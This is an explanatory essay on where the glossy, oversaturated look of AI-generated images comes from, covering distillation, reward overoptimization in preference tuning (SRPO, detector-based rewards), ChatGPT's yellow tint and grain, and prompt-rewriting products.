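Distillation comes last in Krea's pipeline, and researchers have measured its effect on colour more directly, though in video models. *PDMD* (2026) reports two colour measures. Chroma is a colour's distance from grey, and saturation here is the average chroma divided by the average lightness. Wan2.1, an open video model, had a saturation of 0.587 and a chroma of 21.5 when run for its normal 50 steps. The table shows how far five distilled versions, and the original cut to 4 steps, departed from those values:

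| Version | Change in saturation | Change in chroma |
|---|---|---|
| Original cut to 4 steps | +110% | +28% |
| DMD | +21% | +9% |
| rCM | +8% | +10% |
| AnyFlow | +3% | +20% |
| PDMD | −19% | −17% |
| DMD2 | −26% | −17% |

DMD, a common distillation method, raised saturation by about 21%, while its successor DMD2 lowered it by 26%. On a second video model, MiniMax-H3, DMD2 instead raised saturation from 0.405 to 0.520, so the direction of the change can depend on which model a developer distils.

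Which distilled version is most vivid also depends on the measure, with DMD highest by saturation and AnyFlow highest by chroma. AnyFlow raised saturation by only 3% but chroma by 20%, presumably because its videos were brighter as well as more colourful.

Krea used a method related to DMD for Krea 2 and removed the need for guidance at the same time. Lee and colleagues don't report how this changed the colours, so it could have increased or reduced Turbo's saturation.

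### Where each trait has been seen to change

| Trait | What before-and-after evidence exists |
|---|---|
| Strong colour and contrast | High saturation was present in Krea 2 before supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning lowered colour energy with one reward and, judged by eye, raised saturation with another. Distillation has moved saturation in both directions. Guidance adds contrast. |
| Smooth texture | Guidance removed detail from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's pictures, judged by eye. No one has measured skin before and after preference tuning. |
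| Idealised face | Predicted attractiveness rose during tuning against HPSv2.1 and PickScore. |
| Centred subject | It appeared when researchers rewarded Janus-Pro for drawing the right objects, judged by eye. |
| Blurred background | None for any stage. |

The idealised face is therefore the strongest evidence that preference tuning is a source of the look. The main evidence against this is Krea 2's early saturation, which the company reported in one sentence without measurements.

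Researchers could easily fill some of these gaps by scaling the fixed vectors that Meral and colleagues added to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. At zero strength the model is the unchanged base model, and at full strength it recovers most of the PickScore gain. A researcher could generate the same portraits at ten strengths, some between zero and full and some above full, measure colour, blur and skin texture in each, and ask new raters which they prefer. This would give a first estimate of which traits grow with the reward and whether people's approval ever peaks, although scaling the vectors isn't the same as stopping training early.

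## Models tuned to avoid the look

Several developers have tried to make their models' pictures less glossy, and their results help to separate two explanations, both called overoptimization. One is that heavy tuning makes pictures glossy whatever the reward, in which case more tuning should make them glossier. The other is that the reward is at fault, in which case tuning just as heavily toward a different reward should change the look. Results from FLUX.1 Krea favour the second explanation, but Krea changed too many things at once for them to be conclusive. Cleaner tests start from FLUX.1 [dev], whose plastic texture Sangwu Lee complained about, and vary mainly the reward.

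### The same reward model, asked a different question

In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) kept the reward model HPSv2.1 and changed the text it received, a method they call semantic relative preference optimization (SRPO). (This Shen works at Tencent and isn't the Shen of the inpainting experiments.)

HPSv2.1 turns the picture $x$ into one list of numbers, $f(x)$, and the prompt into another, $C$, and scores how well the two line up. Adding a few words to the prompt changes $C$ and therefore changes what the score favours. SRPO scores each picture twice, once with a phrase such as "Realistic photo" in front of the prompt and once with a phrase such as "CG Render", and rewards the difference:

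$$r(x) = f(x)\cdot C_{\text{real}} - f(x)\cdot C_{\text{render}} = f(x)\cdot(C_{\text{real}} - C_{\text{render}}).$$

Any feature that raises the network's score regardless of the wording adds about the same amount to both scores, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Suppose a glossy portrait scores 0.33 as a realistic photo and 0.34 as a render, while a plain portrait scores 0.30 and 0.27. The glossy portrait has the higher photo score, but its difference is −0.01 and the plain portrait's is 0.03, so SRPO pushes the generator toward the plain one.

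The team also applied the reward to the early steps of generation. A generator forms broad shapes in its early steps and texture and colour in its late ones. Similar methods had trained only the late steps, because sending the reward's signal back through the whole process takes a lot of computation and is unstable. Shen and colleagues add known noise to a finished picture, let the model remove a small part of it, and subtract the rest exactly. This gives the reward model a fairly clean picture to score even at an early step. They call this part of the method Direct-Align.

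Using PickScore as the reward, the researchers trained one version of the model on the noisiest quarter of the image generation process, one on the least noisy quarter, which comes last, and one on the whole process. Annotators compared the results for 200 prompts and marked the worst picture if it was too saturated, too smooth or short of detail. They marked the version trained on the last quarter much more often than the others. So how developers optimize a model can add to the gloss even when the reward stays the same, though the annotators' question didn't separate colour from smoothness.

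### A higher score and lower ratings

In the main human evaluation, ten trained annotators and three experts graded pictures from 500 prompts, with five annotators for each prompt. The table shows the share of pictures they graded "excellent" and the average HPSv2.1 score. Every tuned version used HPSv2.1 as its reward, but only SRPO used the difference between the scores for two wordings of the prompt.

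| Version of FLUX.1 [dev] | HPSv2.1 score | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.289 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 8.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align alone | 0.294 | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% |

All four versions tuned on the ordinary score scored higher on it than the original, but none earned a higher overall rating. ReFL had the highest score and the lowest overall rating. Reward overoptimization would produce this pattern. These results are the closest substitute for the missing curve for preference tuning, although they give only two points for each method.

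The ratings in the realism column show that gloss increased, but not that ordinary users would mind, because the guidelines told annotators to lower the grade for oily surfaces, oversaturated colours and overly even texture. The guidelines for aesthetics didn't mention those faults, and reserved "excellent" for pictures that people would want to share or use as wallpaper. None of the four did better than the original on aesthetics either, but only ReFL's drop is much bigger than chance would easily produce.

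The most useful comparison is between the last two rows. Direct-Align alone and SRPO share a base, a reward model and most of a training method, yet "excellent" grades for realism rose from 5.9% with Direct-Align alone to 38.9% with SRPO. SRPO trained for about a third as long (5.3 GPU-hours against 16), but that probably doesn't explain the gain, because stopping early should leave a model close to the original, which received only 8.2%.

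Shen and colleagues used other words to make the model's pictures brighter or darker, and to move its default style toward comics or concept art. Words that were common in the reward model's training prompts worked best. "Painting", the most common, gave the best results, while the rarer "Cyberpunk" produced grid-like artifacts. Hard tuning can therefore produce several different looks, including gloss.

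None of this proves that a bad reward made FLUX.1 [dev] glossy, because a new reward can remove a look whatever caused it. The model had also gone through guidance distillation, and SRPO might have corrected colours that came from that step.

### Red, purple and overexposed

Shen and colleagues also describe a different colour bias in each of three common reward models. They say that tuning against HPSv2 produces reddish tones, PickScore purple ones and ImageReward overexposed areas. They add that earlier work found these models give higher scores to smooth pictures with little detail. *RealGen* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) repeats the claims about red and purple. Neither paper reports measurements of the tints.

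If the tints are real, they probably come from errors in the reward models. One group of raters is unlikely to prefer red and another purple, but neural networks often pick up such accidental patterns. SRPO produced pictures of similar visual quality with either PickScore or HPSv2.1, as one would expect if the subtraction removed each reward model's peculiarities.

A different kind of further tuning also seems to have reduced background blur, one of the glossy traits. *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs* (2026) describes training on pairs of pictures while keeping a record of the noise each picture started from. The paper reports less of FLUX's characteristic blur after this training, along with better realism and fit to the prompt. This before-and-after comparison for blur, which the research on training stages lacked, is evidence against the idea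 that more preference optimization means more blur, although it comes from people promoting their own method.

### Rewarding pictures that pass as photographs

Ye and colleagues tuned FLUX.1 [dev] with a reward that used no human preference data. They rewarded it for fooling two detectors, which are networks trained to tell generated images from real ones. One detector picks up visible signs such as greasy skin and unnatural blur. The other finds traces that people can't easily see, such as odd noise patterns. A third reward, for matching the prompt, kept the model from producing realistic images of the wrong subject.

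They then compared this reward with two preference rewards. Effort, in the table, is a detector not used in training. GPT-5, OpenAI's language model, judged how real the pictures looked and chose between each picture and a real photograph.

| Reward | Effort's realism score (0–100) | GPT-5's realism score (0–100) | Chosen over a photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 43.0 | 12.6% |
| PickScore | 12.8 | 45.2 | 23.0% |
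| HPSv2.1 | 11.5 | 39.0 | 19.1% |
| Detectors | 31.7 | 92.8 | 43.4% |

The detector reward did far better on all three measures. Tuning on preferences lowered Effort's score, but GPT-5 chose the tuned pictures over photographs more often than it chose the original model's. Ye and colleagues write that the two preference rewards pushed the model toward cartoonish or artistic styles and left skin looking oily, and they show examples.

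These results call for caution because GPT-5 produced two of the three measures, and its judgments of realism may differ from a person's. The full system also went through supervised fine-tuning on real photographs before it was trained with the detectors. If the PickScore and HPSv2.1 versions skipped that step, some of the improvement came from the photographs. In Sangwu Lee's experience, fine-tuning on good photographs worked better than using a classifier as a reward, which suggests that the step matters.

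The detector-tuned model scored 13.61 on HPSv3, against 13.58 for the original, and 31.87 on HPSv2.1, against 31.21. A generator can apparently lose the oily skin without lowering its preference scores. This makes it harder to argue that these reward models require gloss, though they may not penalize it.

Hong and colleagues found something similar with an extra reward they built to favor pictures without visible faults. They ask a vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts and use the probability of "no" as the score. They tracked this score while training on the existing rewards, and none of those rewards raised it meaningfully. Optimizing for a preference model doesn't seem to produce this kind of realism as a by-product.

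A generator can overoptimize a detector's score too. It could fool the detector by drawing pores or adding whatever noise the detector associates with cameras. Ye and colleagues' model seems to have learned more than how to fool the two detectors used in its training, because its scores from Effort and GPT-5, which were not used in training, more than doubled. Its average score from Effort was still only 32 out of 100.

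### Wrinkles in Qwen-Image

Alibaba released Qwen-Image in August 2025 and an update, Qwen-Image-2512, that December. According to the model card, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Qwen Image 2512 FP8*, the update "significantly reduces" the AI-generated look, especially in people. Alibaba Cloud compares the two models' images of a couple in their seventies steaming buns in a kitchen, and says the December model rendered precisely the wrinkles that the August model had difficulty rendering.

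Replicate's *Qwen-Image-2512* repeats Alibaba's claim that the update ranked as the strongest open model after more than 10,000 blind comparisons on AI Arena, Alibaba's own platform. If so, voters don't reliably mark images down for wrinkles. But the update also improved lettering and landscape detail, so voters may have preferred it for those reasons.

High preference scores don't easily explain the August model's look. Ye and colleagues noted its overly smooth skin, yet on their 1,000 test prompts it had the lowest HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 scores of all the models they tested, below even SDXL. The smoothness must have had some other source, perhaps the training filter that removed overly complex textures, or a reward unlike HPSv2.1 and HPSv3. Alibaba's comparison of the two versions shows how the pictures changed but doesn't explain what changed in training.

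### The yellow cast

Outsiders can see that a new version of a commercial product has a different default style, but they can't tell whether the company changed the data, the reward, the sampling or the prompt rewriting. OpenAI and Google don't publish those details, and the evidence comes mostly from press tests and user complaints.

ChatGPT's yellow tint is the best-documented case. According to Know Your Meme's *AI Art Becoming Yellow*, people began reporting it in March 2025, when OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT. By May people were joking about it, and by the middle of the year there were tools for removing it.

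Freepik, which sells image tools, tested the complaints in *Fixing OpenAI’s color bias with simple RGB scaling*. It gave the generator reference pictures and asked for exact copies. The copies had slightly lower red, green and blue values, and blue fell by much more than the other two. A vague prompt can't explain this, because the reference picture specified every colour.

Freepik found that multiplying each colour by a fixed factor corrected the tint better than adding a fixed amount. If the generator loses a tenth of the blue everywhere, a bright pixel drops from 200 to 180 and a dark one from 20 to 18. Adding 12 gives 192 and 30, which leaves the bright pixel with too little blue and the dark one with too much. Dividing both by 0.9 restores the original values.

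Such a regular shift could come from a fault in the part of the system that turns the model's output into pixels, or from tuning. Sangwu Lee thought the model had collapsed onto a yellowish palette, and the red and purple biases suggest how a reward model could introduce a tint that no rater wanted. TechRadar's *Tired of that yellow tint in ChatGPT images?* mentions theories about old paintings or warm-toned images in the training data. OpenAI could test for the fault in minutes by passing photographs through the model's encoder and decoder, if it has them. Nobody outside the company can run this test, so the cause remains unknown.

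### From plastic to grain

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 on April 21, 2026 (*Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.0*, 2026). The launch text in The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026) promises results that "feel less AI-generated and more intentionally designed". These aims can conflict, since a designed look may be what people recognise as AI. HotHardware's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Delivers OpenAI's Most Realistic AI Photos Yet* credits the new model with better lighting and texture, and with small imperfections that make pictures seem less synthetic. But its pictures looked glossy in the noodle test three months later. The model also plans a picture before drawing it, which could change its style without any change in what it had learned about skin or light.

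Version 2.5 followed on September 8. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertised "more natural lighting and richer textures". Digital Trends' *ChatGPT Images 2.5 lets you sketch what you want*, which reads like a launch write-up, says textures finally look believable instead of plastic. But Reddit users complained about noise, and one called the product mostly useless for production work.

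TechRadar's reviewer generated only four pictures and got grain despite asking for none. The reviewer did see progress in a picture of a barn owl, which had convincing feathers and none of the plasticky look of earlier AI animals, though the sky behind it was grainy.

The grain may be a new overoptimized trait. Many people now associate smooth skin with AI, so raters may have begun to choose the more textured of two pictures. Tuning could exaggerate that mild preference until grain appears everywhere, as it could exaggerate a mild taste for vivid colour. A reward based on an AI-image detector could also add grain, because detectors examine noise patterns. Grain that appears against the prompt's instructions also resembles the attractive faces that optimizing for a reward model's score produced from a prompt for an unattractive one.

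However, an ordinary technical fault would also appear regardless of the prompt. Version 2.5 makes pictures in as little as half the time, and if it does this by taking fewer steps, it may leave some noise behind. Krea 2 developed unwanted fine patterns during preference tuning, though nobody had rewarded them. OpenAI also puts an invisible watermark in its pictures, which presumably alters pixels slightly. But it says it continues to do so, so the watermark is unlikely to have caused a new complaint.

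Anyone with access to the model could narrow down the cause of the grain by asking for a flat, two-colour logo. If the grain comes from a learned preference for photographic texture, the logo should be mostly free of it, but if it is leftover noise, it should appear there too. OpenAI also sells developers a fast version of the model, Flare, and a slower one, Sunburst. If faster generation causes the grain, Sunburst's skies should have less of it than Flare's. Until someone runs such tests, overoptimization is only a reasonable guess about the cause.

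PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing* reports that OpenAI introduced version 2.6 on November 4, 2026. The article lists improvements in speed, consistent editing and animated GIFs, but does not mention grain.

### Flat pictures and phone pictures

Google's users have made the opposite complaint. In August 2026, TechRadar's *‘Now, almost every image looks flat or cartoonish’* described a Reddit thread in which people claimed that Nano Banana 2 had got worse, and one suspected Google of reducing its quality on purpose. The journalist was sceptical because Google hadn't announced an update since February.

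Google may have changed the product without announcing it. But the thread compared Nano Banana 2 with ChatGPT, which had received a new image model in April, and a picture that looked fine in February may look flat beside a newer rival's. That would be the same effect as in Linus Lee's television shop example, and it's a reason to distrust complaints about a look as evidence that a model has changed.

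Johnson's article in The Verge, about how well Nano Banana Pro imitates phone photos, suggests that a generator can also avoid gloss by copying a worse camera. This is one journalist's impression, but Ye and colleagues saw the same thing happen in an automated system. Besides tuning the generator, they trained a language model to rewrite prompts so that the resulting pictures would fool the detectors. After training, it added requests for imperfections and phrases such as "shot on iPhone". Phone photos have a recognizable look too, so a generator that imitates them in every picture still has a default style, though a different one.

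### Changing only the prompt

Magnific, formerly Freepik, launched Magnific One in October 2026 and says it did not change the underlying models. According to Infobae, the product sets the composition, style, lens and visual treatment before it generates anything. A draft mode makes 8 or 16 rough pictures from one prompt, with different compositions and moods. The user picks one, and a final mode produces it at high resolution.

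If the claim holds up, the underlying models can produce a much wider range of styles than they do by default. This suggests that narrowing leaves those other styles available, and it fits the view that the glossy look comes partly from how models fill in short prompts. The drafts may matter as much as the added words, because a user who picks one picture out of 16 applies their own taste instead of the average rater's.

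The experiments on FLUX.1 [dev] suggest that better prompts can't fully remove the gloss, because some of it is in the weights. Shen and colleagues added realism words to 200 photo prompts for the original model, and annotators still preferred SRPO's pictures, which were made without those words. In Ye and colleagues' system, tuning raised the share of pictures that GPT-5 chose over real photographs from 12.6% to 43.4%, and adding the prompt rewriter raised it to 50.2%, though the rewriter would probably have added more on an untuned model. Testing Magnific's claim would mean giving the same short prompts to Magnific One and its underlying model, then having people judge the results without knowing which model made them.
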